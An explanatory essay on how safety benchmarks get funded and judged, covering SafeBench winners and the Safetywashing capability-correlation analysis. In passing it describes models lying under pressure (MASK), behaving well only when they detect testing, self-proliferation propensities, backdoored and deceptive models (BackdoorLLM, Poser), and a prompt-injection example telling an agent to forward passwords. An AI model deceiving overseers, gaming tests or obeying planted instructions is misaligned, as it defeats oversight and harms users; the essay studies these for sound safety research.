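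In *Devising ML Metrics*, the Center argues that a benchmark's success depends on many features that multiply together, such as ease of use, cost, and how hard the score is to game. Suppose there are six such features, each rated from 0 to 1. A benchmark rated 0.9 on all six has an influence of 0.9^6, or about 0.53, which is 34 times the influence of one rated 0.5 on all six (about 0.016). A few benchmarks will therefore have most of the influence, and presumably most of the side effects too. Judges who are good at picking benchmarks that will catch on are also picking those where a mistake about side effects would do the most harm.

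Too few good safety benchmarks will probably be built if nobody pays for them. Most researchers compete on established benchmarks to gain prestige, and creating a new one is risky, especially for junior researchers. AI companies have the skills, but few would want to publish a test that makes their own models look bad. Governments may want such tests but usually lack the expertise to write them. The conceptual work is also unusually hard. Scoring a model's honesty, for example, requires first deciding what it means for a model to believe something.

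Funding more benchmarks also produces more side effects, which are hard to judge in advance, partly because a system often has to be more capable in some respect to be safe. A designer can still ask which abilities developers would build to score well, and how those abilities would affect investment and deployment. Someone with a wider view could analyse many candidate benchmarks and publish a list of ten that look good on balance. This is reasonable advice for designers, but it doesn't give prize judges a way to decide which entries to reject.

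The 2022 announcement didn't provide such a rule either. The organisers asked for ideas that "motivate or advance research that reduces existential risks from AI" and set no separate condition about capabilities. For examples, they linked to the survey in which Hendrycks and Woodside had considered, area by area, whether safety work adds to general capabilities. That survey included the warnings about the Brier score and about confusing accuracy with honesty. However, the organisers also named forecasting as a possible application, the area where Hendrycks and Woodside were most worried about externalities they couldn't rule out.

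The lack of a rule might have mattered more as the competition grew. In a comment under the Center for AI Safety's announcement, one reader welcomed prizes large enough to attract serious work from people outside the existing community, who were the least likely to have heard of capabilities externalities.

The organisers cancelled the competition, which was supposed to accept submissions until August 2023, so nobody found out how the judges would have handled such entries. The money came from the Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt two weeks after the competition was announced. A commenter who had no part in the decision to cancel thought the competition had lost its funding.

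### A rule from the National Science Foundation

A few months later, the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, wrote a version of the test into its eligibility rules. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited American universities and nonprofits to apply for a share of $20 million over two years, with up to $800,000 for smaller projects and up to $1.5 million for larger ones. (A *learning-enabled system* is one with machine-learning components, such as a self-driving car.) The foundation ran the programme with two private funders, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards the cost.

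The solicitation starts from the premise that safety requires more than improvements in accuracy, efficiency and scalability. It excludes projects whose safety gains would come "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy on standard tasks. For example, a proposal to make a self-driving car safer just by training a more accurate vision system would be out of scope, but a proposal for a monitor that detects when the vision system is given unfamiliar input would qualify, even if the monitor also improved accuracy a little.

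The foundation's criterion is close to item 14 on the x-risk sheet, which covers safety gained through capabilities. It is much nearer to the weak form of the test than to the strict one, because it concerns where a safety gain comes from and doesn't limit how much capabilities improve alongside it. The mixed method in the anomaly-detection example fails the strict form but would meet the foundation's criterion, because most of its safety gain didn't come from better accuracy.

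The foundation also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, presumably because it pays for computer security elsewhere. Hendrycks and Woodside had considered resistance to attack one of the areas with the smallest effects on general capabilities, so the foundation wasn't selecting for low externalities alone.

The National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million in the programme's first round. Applicants had to define the safety property precisely, state the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would validate it. For larger projects, validation had to include experiments on an actual system. The foundation returned proposals without review if they lacked a required section, but no required section covered the project's effect on capabilities. An applicant could therefore comply with the exclusion by describing the project in the right way, and reviewers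 would have to decide from a 15-page description whether the safety gain was separate from any gain in capabilities.

The solicitation covers research proposals, and the foundation was wary of judging safety by a fixed set of test questions, which it thought gave only limited assurance in unfamiliar conditions. But the solicitation's exclusion could easily be applied to benchmarks. A funder could refuse to pay for any safety benchmark on which scores rise mainly because models get better at standard tasks. To apply that rule, the funder would need scores from a range of models, which the foundation did not ask anyone to provide.

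### SafeBench

The Center for AI Safety tried again in March 2024 with a competition called SafeBench. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, provided $250,000, enough for three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. This time the Center wanted finished benchmarks with source code and accepted only those released after the competition opened. Entries had to address robustness, monitoring, alignment or "safety applications", the same four categories as in 2022. Hendrycks was again a judge, now with Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, Bo Li of the University of Chicago, and Mark Greaves of AI2050, a research funding programme.

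The organisers' rules now said that, to encourage progress in safety without encouraging general advances in capabilities, "benchmarks must clearly delineate safety and capabilities". This could mean that a safety score should exclude general ability, as the relative robustness score of 2019 was designed to do, or that a benchmark should report safety and ability separately, so that readers can see which improved. Jiminy Cricket reports immorality and completion side by side, so it would satisfy the second reading but not necessarily the first. A leaderboard based on the first reading would give developers less reason to work on capabilities.

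A directory of competitions, *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, lists six criteria for judging SafeBench entries: whether the benchmark clearly assessed the safety of AI systems, whether progress on it would be beneficial, whether its measurements were fine-grained, how easily others could evaluate systems on it, whether it was suitably difficult, and whether it came with code. The criterion about progress concerns what developers do after the benchmark is released. To apply it, a judge has to imagine companies competing for the highest score and decide whether the world would be better off if they succeeded.

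By default, entrants had to publish their code and data. If an entry concerned a dangerous capability, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack, the organisers would decide case by case whether to release the dataset. This exception is sensible, since a collection of dangerous tasks can be used to train models as well as test them. It doesn't help with general capabilities, though, because a dataset can contain nothing dangerous and still help developers build better models.

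### What won

The competition received nearly a hundred entries, and the Center for AI Safety announced the eight winners in its 2025 newsletter issue *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. The last column of the table shows what a better result on each winning benchmark ordinarily means.

| Winner | Prize | Contents | Meaning of a better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | 40 professional-level hacking exercises | The model is better at hacking |
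| AgentDojo | $50,000 | 97 tasks and over 600 security tests for agents that use tools | The agent does its job and resists hidden instructions |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Many ways to plant hidden behaviour in language models | The model or its defences resist tampering |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | 40 critical flaws in real web applications | The agent is better at exploiting flaws |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | 20,000 text prompts and 8,000 image inputs for getting round a model's restrictions | The model resists more of them |
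| Poser | $20,000 | 324 pairs of models, each with one aligned and one deceptive member | The detector finds the deceptive model |
| SAD | $20,000 | Over 13,000 questions on a model's awareness of itself and its situation | The model knows more about itself |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Biological laboratory protocols with errors in them | The model is better at correcting laboratory work |

A higher score on four of the eight benchmarks (Cybench, CVE-Bench, SAD and BioLP-bench) means that a model has more of an ability that could be dangerous. These four received $110,000, or 44% of the money. SAD measures situational awareness, which could be dangerous because a model that can tell when people are testing it could behave well only during tests.

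AgentDojo is the easier of the first-prize winners to defend. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as email or a web browser. In a *prompt injection* attack, somebody hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, an agent summarising its user's inbox might open a message containing instructions to forward every password it finds. According to Invariant Labs, the company that developed AgentDojo with ETH Zurich, the benchmark tests both how useful and how secure agents are under attack.

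Separate scores are important here because either one is easy to misread alone. An agent that does nothing would never leak a password, and a clumsy agent might seem secure because it can't follow the attacker's instructions either. Suppose, with invented results, that an agent completes 60 of the 97 tasks and obeys 30% of the attacks. The scores would show a gain in security if a filter cut the share of attacks obeyed to 10% while the agent still completed 60 tasks, and a gain in capability if a more able model completed 75 tasks but still obeyed 30% of the attacks. AgentDojo therefore meets the "delineate" rule on its second reading, and safer agents are a clear benefit.

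AgentDojo probably still has some capabilities externality. The release includes realistic tasks in a working environment, which developers can use to improve ordinary tool use. Security also makes agents easier to sell, though that doesn't count under Hendrycks and Mazeika's definition. A leaderboard that ranked agents by utility alone would turn AgentDojo into a capability benchmark, much as the choice of score changes what Jiminy Cricket rewards.

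Cybench is harder to reconcile with the criteria. It consists of *capture the flag* exercises in six areas, including web security and cryptography. In each exercise, a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and finds a hidden piece of text as proof. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* credits Cybench to a team of computer science students led by a law student, with guidance from professors of law and computer science.

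Progress on Cybench isn't clearly beneficial if it means higher scores. Defenders can use the same skills to find and repair flaws, but an exercise that ends with a successful break-in rewards the attacker's part of the work. General improvements in programming or planning would also raise the score. If progress is defined this way, Cybench shouldn't have won a prize whose criteria included whether progress would be beneficial.

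The judges must have had another kind of benefit in mind. By the time of the award, the American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had already used Cybench to evaluate leading models. A company that learns its model can break into systems can restrict access or add safeguards before release. This benefit comes from the measurement, whether or not anyone tries to raise the score, and depends on people treating Cybench as a warning rather than a target. That is a good reason to want such a test, but the published criterion doesn't distinguish between the two uses.

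The organisers withheld none of the winning work under their policy on dangerous datasets. The Center for AI Safety announced that the papers, code and datasets for all eight winners were public, including the hacking and biology benchmarks. Cybench probably posed little risk as training material because it has only 40 exercises, but anyone could now use a published test as a target.

Poser, which won a smaller prize, fits the original idea best. It supplies the models, and entrants compete to tell the aligned ones from the deceptive ones using only their internal workings, so nobody can do better by submitting a more capable model. Supplying the models would protect an anomaly-detection leaderboard in the same way. However, the deception in Poser is artificial, so a detector that succeeds there might miss deception that arises on its own.

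The Center for AI Safety evidently thought it acceptable for some benchmark work to measure capabilities. Its *Field Building* page lists SafeBench directly after Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely hard questions meant to test general ability.

### Paying for capability measurement

In November 2023, four months before SafeBench opened, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of what language-model agents can do. It offered grants of $300,000 to $3 million each and eventually gave out $25 million, a hundred times the SafeBench prize fund. Some experts expected these agents to outperform professionals at nearly every job within five to twenty years, and others thought the technology would soon stall. Existing benchmarks couldn't settle this disagreement. MMLU and MATH, for example, consist of self-contained questions, whereas most jobs involve long, open-ended tasks.

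Open Philanthropy wanted tests that would show whether agents were close to replacing people in major professions, causing large-scale destruction, or greatly speeding up research, especially research on AI. It preferred tasks from real jobs, including at least one that would take a human expert several hours, and scores that would rise gradually as agents improved. One suitably consequential task, proposed by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, was to have an AI system make a million dollars.

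The exclusions are almost the reverse of the SafeBench rules. Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund tests of values or ethics, such as ETHICS, or tests of whether an agent resists jailbreaks and prompt injection, so AgentDojo would have been ineligible. Cybench would have fitted well, since Open Philanthropy suggested hacking tasks as a possible benchmark in the slides for its webinar *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs* (2023; RFPs are requests for proposals). Like the capabilities-externalities test, the call discouraged work to improve capabilities. It excluded projects whose main purpose was to design better agents, but allowed incidental improvements that researchers made while collecting the first scores.

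Open Philanthropy called the argument that such benchmarks might accelerate dangerous AI "plausible" and judged the risks real but smaller than the benefits. One of the webinar slides included the question "What about the capabilities externalities?" The presenter answered that researchers could keep some benchmarks private. For most others, the presenter thought better governance and agreement about capabilities would outweigh the acceleration.

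Ajeya Cotra, who led the initiative, checked her judgement with others before the launch. In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, Cotra (2023) wrote that a benchmark might speed up AI by revealing commercial uses and attracting investment, or by helping researchers refine their designs and training methods faster. She told the people she surveyed by email, "I expect this work to shorten timelines to superhuman AI". She thought the work would still be worthwhile if it convinced people that powerful AI was near, assuming it was, and let governments and companies tie precautions to measured capabilities.

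In terms of the margin of safety, she believed s was larger than c but c was above zero, so by her own account her proposal failed the strict form of the test. It was also a version of the old argument for advancing AI so that people notice the danger, but unlike many people who make that argument, she stated the downside and asked whether others thought it was worth accepting.

Cotra wrote to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time on existential risk from AI for years, to guard against the unilateralist's curse, the danger of one over-optimistic group acting alone. Thirty replied, including Bostrom and Muehlhauser, whose answers are private. Leaving aside whether the money could do more good elsewhere, 11 respondents were positive about the call, 14 leaned positive, 4 had no idea and 1 leaned negative. The group was less comfortable on first instinct. Only 16 liked the idea, and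 11 felt torn.

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 people asked (53%) would still have been in favour. The result does depend on whom Cotra chose to ask, as she acknowledged. She had tried to include academics, company employees, policy specialists and people from other schools of thought. A survey of this kind limits the effect of one person's eccentric judgement, but it does little to correct a mistake that the whole community shares.

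Four respondents let her publish their comments, which show more disagreement than the totals. Nate Soares, who answered "No idea", doubted the benefits. He thought evaluations might give a false sense of security and saw no workable plan for responding once they revealed dangerous capabilities. If he is right, s is close to zero and even a small c is too much. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but worried about what the grants would pay for. He thought fine-tuning runs costing less than about $1 million seemed acceptable, but a $5 million run to train leading models in various game environments seemed bad. Jonathan Uesato was positive about the call and even more confident about tests of specifically dangerous capabilities, because they are more focused on safety and less directly tied to general progress.

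Daniel Kokotajlo was as confident as he ever gets about AI strategy, but he thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time. The survey's main question excluded that consideration, so a vote in favour didn't mean the voter thought capability benchmarks were the best use of $25 million.

Habryka's concern about what the money would support came up again after Open Philanthropy made its grants. The forum post *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* complained that at least two had gone to professors who were themselves developing agents. One was $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a software engineering benchmark under Karthik Narasimhan, who described his goal as building intelligent agents. The call's rules allowed this because they restricted a project's purpose, not the researchers' other interests. People who build agents know where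 agents fail, so they are good at writing hard tests, but they are also well placed to use those tests to build better agents, and software engineering is among the most valuable things an agent can do.

Open Philanthropy put more emphasis on danger in a new call in February 2025. It wanted harder tests of agents that were "directly relevant to global catastrophic risks", partly because models had already reached or nearly reached the maximum score on some existing tests. This is closer to what Uesato preferred. A drawback of measuring capabilities this way is that a funder who wants continued warning has to keep paying for harder tests, each of which gives developers a new target.

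### The four sets of rules compared

The funders differed in how they treated capabilities, but all relied mainly on argument and expert judgement. None of the rules described here required applicants to test a range of models and report how strongly scores on a proposed benchmark correlated with general ability.

| Programme | What the funder judged | Who judged | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prizes, 2022 | Whether an idea would help reduce existential risk | Three AI researchers | A short write-up, with experiments optional |
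| National Science Foundation, 2023 | Whether safety gains came mainly from better standard performance | The foundation and its reviewers | A research plan with a way to validate safety |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | Whether a test would reveal consequential abilities, at an acceptable cost in acceleration | Its own staff, after a survey of 30 specialists | Proposals for the tests, and survey answers on acceleration |
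| SafeBench, 2024–2025 | Whether a benchmark separated safety from capabilities and progress on it would be beneficial | Four judges | A finished benchmark with a paper or write-up and code |

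## Measuring how far safety benchmarks follow general capability, 2024–2026

None of those funders asked applicants for a statistic, but in July 2024, four months after SafeBench opened, a team based mainly at the Center for AI Safety published one in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024). *Safetywashing* tested dozens of language models on capability and safety benchmarks and calculated how closely the two kinds of score were correlated. Hendrycks supplied the idea and Mazeika was a co-author, so both helped turn the question from their 2022 paper into a measurement.

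*Safetywashing* means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. For example, a company might train a larger model and advertise its higher score on a truthfulness benchmark as safety progress. Ren and colleagues thought companies did this for public relations and researchers did it to win grants. They also thought people tended to count anything by a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research.

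The researchers distrusted verbal arguments about which areas count as safety, and for most areas they listed plausible arguments on both sides. For example, one could argue that resistance to attack has little to do with intelligence, since tolerating poison doesn't make a person more intelligent, or that a robust model generalises better and generalisation is the essence of intelligence. When the researchers measured several robustness benchmarks, some followed general capability closely and others didn't.

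### From a table of scores to a correlation

The calculation starts with a table of scores, with one row for each model and one column for each capability benchmark. The team standardised each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate the rest.

*Principal component analysis* then gives each benchmark a weight. It chooses the weights that make the weighted total of the scores vary as much as possible between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This total is the *first principal component*, and Ren and colleagues used it as a capabilities score:

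capabilities score of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w_b zᵢ_b

Here b is the number of benchmarks, w₁ is the weight on the first benchmark, and zᵢ₁ is model i's standardised score on it. The team then ranked the models twice, by capabilities score and by score on a safety benchmark. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is the benchmark's *capabilities correlation*. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The team arranged every safety score so that higher meant safer.

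In the invented example below, four models take three capability benchmarks. The last two columns give their scores on two safety tests.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 10 | −1.82 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 5 | −1.28 | 30 | 90 |
| C | 50 | 80 | 15 | 1.28 | 50 | 70 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 20 | 1.82 | 70 | 50 |

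Knowledge has a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 11.2, so model A's standardised score is (30 − 45)/11.2, or −1.34. Its other two are −1.34 for reasoning and −0.45 for maths. The analysis gives weights of 0.61 to knowledge and 0.56 to each of the others. Knowledge gets slightly more because its scores agree best with the other two columns. Model A's capabilities score is therefore

0.61 × (−1.34) + 0.56 × (−1.34) + 0.56 × (−0.45) = −1.82

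The component explains 82% of the variance in the three columns, so a single number describes these models fairly well.

Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6S/[n(n² − 1)], where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. On the truthfulness test, only A and B swap places, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. On the attack test, S is 14 and the correlation is −0.4. With only four models, a random order would reach 0.8 or more one time in six, so a real study needs many more models.

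Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 27 base models, all with openly available weights. A base model has only learned to predict text, while a chat model is also trained to follow instructions. Their capabilities score, calculated from 12 benchmarks including MMLU and MATH, explained 70.8% of the variance among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. The team left GPT-4o, then one of the strongest commercial models, out of the main analysis for technical reasons.

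They also correlated safety scores with the amount of computation used in training, estimated as 6 × parameters × words or word fragments in the training data. The results were mostly similar to those for capability, because capability closely follows computation.

The paper based its standard for a high correlation on pairs of capability benchmarks, whose correlations averaged 0.675. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 0.815. The paper classed anything below 0.40 as low. This cut-off is rather precise for so few models. Even with 26 independent models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.40 would be roughly 0 to 0.7, and these models weren't independent, since eight belonged to one family, Qwen 1.5.

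### What they found

Around half of the safety benchmarks followed general capability closely. The table shows results for chat models and, where labeled, for image classifiers.

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Misconceptions | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.81 |
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
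| Calibration | Brier score on MMLU | 0.96 |
| Calibration | Root-mean-square calibration error on MMLU | 0.20 |
| Resisting attacks | ANLI | 0.82 |
| Resisting attacks | AdvGLUE | 0.66 |
| Resisting attacks | AdvGLUE++ | 0.46 |
| Resisting attacks | Three sets of jailbreaks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Resisting attacks (images) | ImageNet-A | 0.98 |
| Resisting attacks (images) | Small changes computed to mislead the classifier | −0.42 |
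| Bias | BBQ, with enough information to answer | 0.77 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous | −0.37 |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Flattery | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Behaviour in games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.46 to −0.53 |
| Dangerous knowledge | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For calibration and images, the team used accuracy on the relevant dataset in place of the capabilities score.

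The ETHICS result fits Hendrycks's earlier work, as larger models had done better on the benchmark from the start. Results on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and MT-Bench, where a language model imitates such judgements, support the 2022 objection that users prefer smarter models.

The result for TruthfulQA is more surprising, because larger models had done worse on it in 2021, yet by 2024 scores followed capability about as closely as MMLU scores did. However, when chat models wrote their own answers, the correlation with capability depended on the scoring. It was 0.73 if answers had to be both truthful and informative, but only 0.33 if truthfulness alone counted. A weak model that declines to comment loses points only under the combined score.

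The calibration results match the warning that Hendrycks and Woodside had given about the Brier score. Ren and colleagues explained the difference by splitting the score into two parts:

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and a is how often it is right when it states that confidence. The first part is the squared calibration error. The second mostly reflects accuracy, because it shrinks as a approaches 1. Both weather forecasters in the earlier example were perfectly calibrated, so their first part is zero and their Brier scores come entirely from the second: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Root-mean-square calibration error leaves out the second part, so a model can't lower this error just by becoming more accurate.

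In the robustness group, ANLI, like ImageNet-A, consists of examples that fooled particular older models. Newer models mostly solved both by being better in general. AdvGLUE adds typos, rewordings and irrelevant sentences to ordinary language tasks. The same tasks without these changes had a correlation of 0.62 with general capability, so the changes did almost nothing to separate robustness from ability. But more capable models weren't better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions.

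The bias results also depend on small differences in design. BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups. In the ambiguous version, the model lacks the information to answer and may fall back on a stereotype. The other version supplies that information, which makes it an ordinary reading test. The BBQ paper presented this second version as a comparison, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models.

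### MACHIAVELLI and WMDP

MACHIAVELLI is a collection of text-based choose-your-own-adventure games that scores agents on seeking power, doing harm and achieving goals. Like Jiminy Cricket, it tests how an agent behaves. Ren and colleagues contrasted it with ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises wrongdoing. They offered this distinction between knowledge and propensity as a useful guess, but warned readers not to rely on it without measuring.

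The numbers for MACHIAVELLI aren't reliable enough to support the distinction. In both versions of the paper, Ren and colleagues state that a positive correlation means more capable models are safer. In the NeurIPS conference version, they gave correlations of 0.46 for power, 0.48 for disutility to others and 0.55 for ethical violations, and concluded that more capable models seek less power. In the longer version, the correlations are −0.46, −0.50 and −0.53, so more capable models behaved worse. The figures are nearly the same apart from their signs, so somebody probably reversed a sign in one version, but the longer version contains no explanation of the change. Ren and colleagues do mention there that MACHIAVELLI scores hardly varied between models, so the ranking may mean little in either direction.

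For chat models, the correlation between the ambiguous BBQ questions and general capability also changed between versions, from 0.29 to −0.37. The conference version used 22 chat models and 14 capability benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The longer version instead tested GPQA as a safety benchmark, because researchers use it to study how people could supervise systems that know more than they do, and found a correlation of 0.78 with general capability. Most of the main results, including those for ETHICS and TruthfulQA, barely changed.

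WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that could help someone cause mass harm. Developers can use it to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model. Ren and colleagues reversed the accuracy score, so that knowing less counted as safer, and found that more capable models scored as less safe. The correlations with general capability were −0.88 for biology, −0.81 for chemistry and −0.86 for computer security. They concluded that WMDP is hard to use for safetywashing, since training a more capable model tends to worsen the score.

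### Advice to benchmark builders

Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report its capabilities correlation and look for safety properties that don't follow capability. They also wanted people to recheck correlations as training methods change.

The team preferred scores designed to remove the influence of capability, because researchers tend to ignore instructions about how to use a benchmark. The 2019 relative robustness score did this, but later researchers drifted back to scores that reward general accuracy. In anomaly detection, researchers often keep the classifier fixed, but the team doubted this custom would last if a benchmark became very popular and using a better general model were the easiest way to score higher.

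In the conference version, Ren and colleagues also advised researchers to choose benchmarks that have low correlations with general capability and then develop training techniques that raise those correlations. They reasoned that once a safety property improves along with capability, every developer who pursues capability will improve it too, and safety researchers can move on to something else. They thought learning from human feedback had already achieved this for toxic language. Under this view, a high correlation can be a good sign if the benchmark really captures the problem, even though it makes the benchmark a poor measure of what safety researchers have added.

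### What changed from 2022

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika judged methods by how far each one raised a model above the trend line in their anomaly-detection plot. Ren and colleagues used a similar line to judge benchmarks, checking how tightly models clustered around it. They compared models that other people had already trained, so they didn't need to apply a method to one model and withhold it from another.

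This avoided the main obstacle to testing a benchmark, but it also changed the question. A correlation between existing models' scores can show that a company could pass off a capability gain as safety progress, which is the problem named in the paper's title. It doesn't show whether publishing the benchmark caused any capability gain, so it can't establish a capabilities externality.

ImageNet-A scores have a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy, but this doesn't show that the benchmark sped up progress in image classification. Developers were improving classifiers for other reasons, and the correlation would have been much the same if Hendrycks and colleagues hadn't released the dataset until 2024. To show that ImageNet-A sped up progress, one would need evidence that its release led somebody to do work they wouldn't otherwise have done, or to do it sooner. A high correlation could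 even make a benchmark less influential, because developers will get a better score without aiming for it.

Of the 12 capability benchmarks, MATH had the lowest correlation with the chat models' capabilities score, at 0.62. ETHICS and TruthfulQA were both above 0.8. By correlation alone, MATH would look less like a capability benchmark than either, although its creators openly aimed to improve mathematical ability.

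A low correlation with general capability does not guarantee that a benchmark is harmless. A benchmark that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledged that a low correlation may come from a flawed dataset, such as one with too few questions to detect small improvements. The correlation also does not reflect what comes with the questions. A set of games, for example, can be useful for training agents whether or not today's stronger models behave better in them.

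Negative correlations are even easier to misread, because the sign depends on which direction the designer calls safe. MMLU accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the capabilities score. Scoring MMLU by the percentage of wrong answers would change that to −0.83. Reversing WMDP's scores makes more sense, since ignorance of how to make weapons is a reasonable goal for a model. But the reversal depends on a judgment about what developers should want, and a developer who wants a model that is good at biology can still treat higher original scores as better.

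### Objections to the correlations

Several readers raised objections in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post that summarises the paper. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that AI methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat those that don't. The post applies this argument to safety, advising researchers not to work on problems that larger models will solve anyway.

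One commenter thought the correlations reflected the history of AI more than the benchmarks themselves. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have usually had more safety training, so safety scores could rise with capability even if capability contributed nothing. The commenter added that WMDP's correlation would start to turn positive if developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models.

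The paper's own results support this. On jailbreaks written by people, the correlation with capability was −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. On a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks, it was −0.20 among base models and 0.40 among chat models. Chat training evidently changed the relationship between capability and safety, and chat models differ in how much safety training they have had.

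One author agreed that a correlation doesn't establish a causal or intrinsic link, and didn't expect correlations found in one set of models to persist in more capable ones or in models trained with new safety techniques. The author defended the correlations as a practical starting point for predicting which safety problems will remain as models grow, but thought the method made most sense for models trained in the same way, or even for a single family. That restriction would reduce the problem of newer models having more safety training, but leave far fewer models for calculating correlations.

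The commenter also pointed out that anyone could lower a benchmark's correlation by picking more models with safety training. In the four-model example, removing model D raises the attack test's correlation from −0.4 to 0.5. The author acknowledged in reply that the figures depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks, but didn't offer a rule for choosing either. A fixed public list of models would make such manipulation harder.

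Another question was why the team used principal components instead of averaging the capability benchmarks. The author thought it was more principled to give extra weight to benchmarks that better distinguish between models, but suspected an average would give very similar results. In the four-model example, an average puts the models in the same order, so both correlations stay the same.

Another reader asked about the steepness of the trend. Suppose the weakest model scores 70% on a safety benchmark, the strongest scores 72%, and the rest fall in order between them. The correlation is perfect, but no company could advertise a gain of two percentage points as a breakthrough, whereas a real safety technique might add twenty. An author conceded that the paper should have discussed how much scores vary between models. Anyone who reports a capabilities correlation should probably include the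 range of scores too.

The post also says its correlation analysis applies only to *hill-climbing* benchmarks, whose scores researchers try to raise, and not to *diagnostic* ones, which show whether a model has reached some threshold of capability. But as with Cybench, a benchmark's users decide which kind it is, and the same benchmark can be both.

The correlations also depend on which benchmarks make up the capabilities score. For the conference version, Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis with separate scores for mathematics, knowledge and common sense. TruthfulQA had a correlation of 0.61 with mathematics and 0.86 with knowledge. The computer-security part of WMDP had a correlation of −0.65 with mathematics and −0.96 with knowledge. Seven of the 12 capabilities benchmarks in the longer version belong to the common-sense group, and none of the 12 involves an agent carrying out a long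 task. A capabilities score for today's models would need a different mix of benchmarks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a more up-to-date measure of general capability called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assumed that each model has a single capability C and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and that these determine the model's score:

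score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A much weaker model scores close to 0% and a much stronger one close to 100%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Ho and colleagues estimated C at 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

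A major advantage of this approach is that the models don't all have to be scored on the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the 6,802 in a full table. The method can compare an old model scored only on easy benchmarks with a new one scored only on hard benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link the two sets. The 2024 method needs a full table, in which many easy benchmarks would no longer separate the best models.

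A researcher could correlate safety scores with the index instead of the first principal component. This would include recent commercial models and put more weight on coding and agents. But the index would still describe general capability with one number, which Ho and colleagues called an oversimplification. Their formula underestimated Claude models on a coding benchmark and overestimated several of them on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A safety benchmark that depends heavily on coding could therefore look less related to capability than it is.

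According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index uses each model's highest score on each benchmark across settings, such as how long the model is allowed to reason. A safety benchmark run at a lower setting would test a weaker configuration than the one the index reflects.

*Frontier Lag* also reports a correlation of 0.93 between the index and Chatbot Arena ratings, across 53 models. Ren and colleagues tested Chatbot Arena as an alignment benchmark in 2024 and concluded that it mostly measured capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) used Chatbot Arena ratings as its measure of capability.

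### Later tests of the same question

*PropensityBench* measures how inclined models are to misbehave in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. The correlation between safety and Chatbot Arena rating was only about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings but was among the worst behaved. Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly rated, and it behaved much better than most models rated above it. Differences in training probably explain this contrast better than differences in capability, so a low correlation across companies can hide large effects of how each company trains its models.

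The Center for AI Safety also followed its own advice about truthfulness by working with the data company Scale AI on a large dataset that measures honesty separately from accuracy (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *The MASK Benchmark*). Larger models were more accurate on it but no more honest. Most leading models did well on older truthfulness tests, yet many of them lied when the researchers pressured them to. The researchers could also make models more honest by intervening directly in their internal representations. This is good evidence, of a kind no correlation could provide, that developers can raise the score without building a more capable model.

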